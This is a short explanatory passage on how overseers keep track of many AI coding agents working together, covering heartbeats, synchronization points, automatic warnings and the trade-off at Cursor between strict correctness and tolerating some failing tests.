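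Heartbeats mostly help the overseer, since they improve the quality of the work only if someone restarts the agents that have stopped. Synchronization points give the overseer a tested version of the whole project and a natural time to approve or redirect it, but they slow the agents down. Automatic reports of foreseeable surprises help both the overseer and the affected agents, because they can all get the same warning.

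The two aims sometimes conflict. When Cursor required the code to be completely correct before every saved change, one small error could stop the group's progress because many agents would rush to fix it. Work went much faster once Cursor accepted a small, steady number of errors. But in a project that always has some failing tests, an overseer can't easily tell a serious new fault from one that an agent is about to fix. Lin suggests having an agent regularly copy the project and repair the copy before release. An overseer could test that copy while the other agents keep working.
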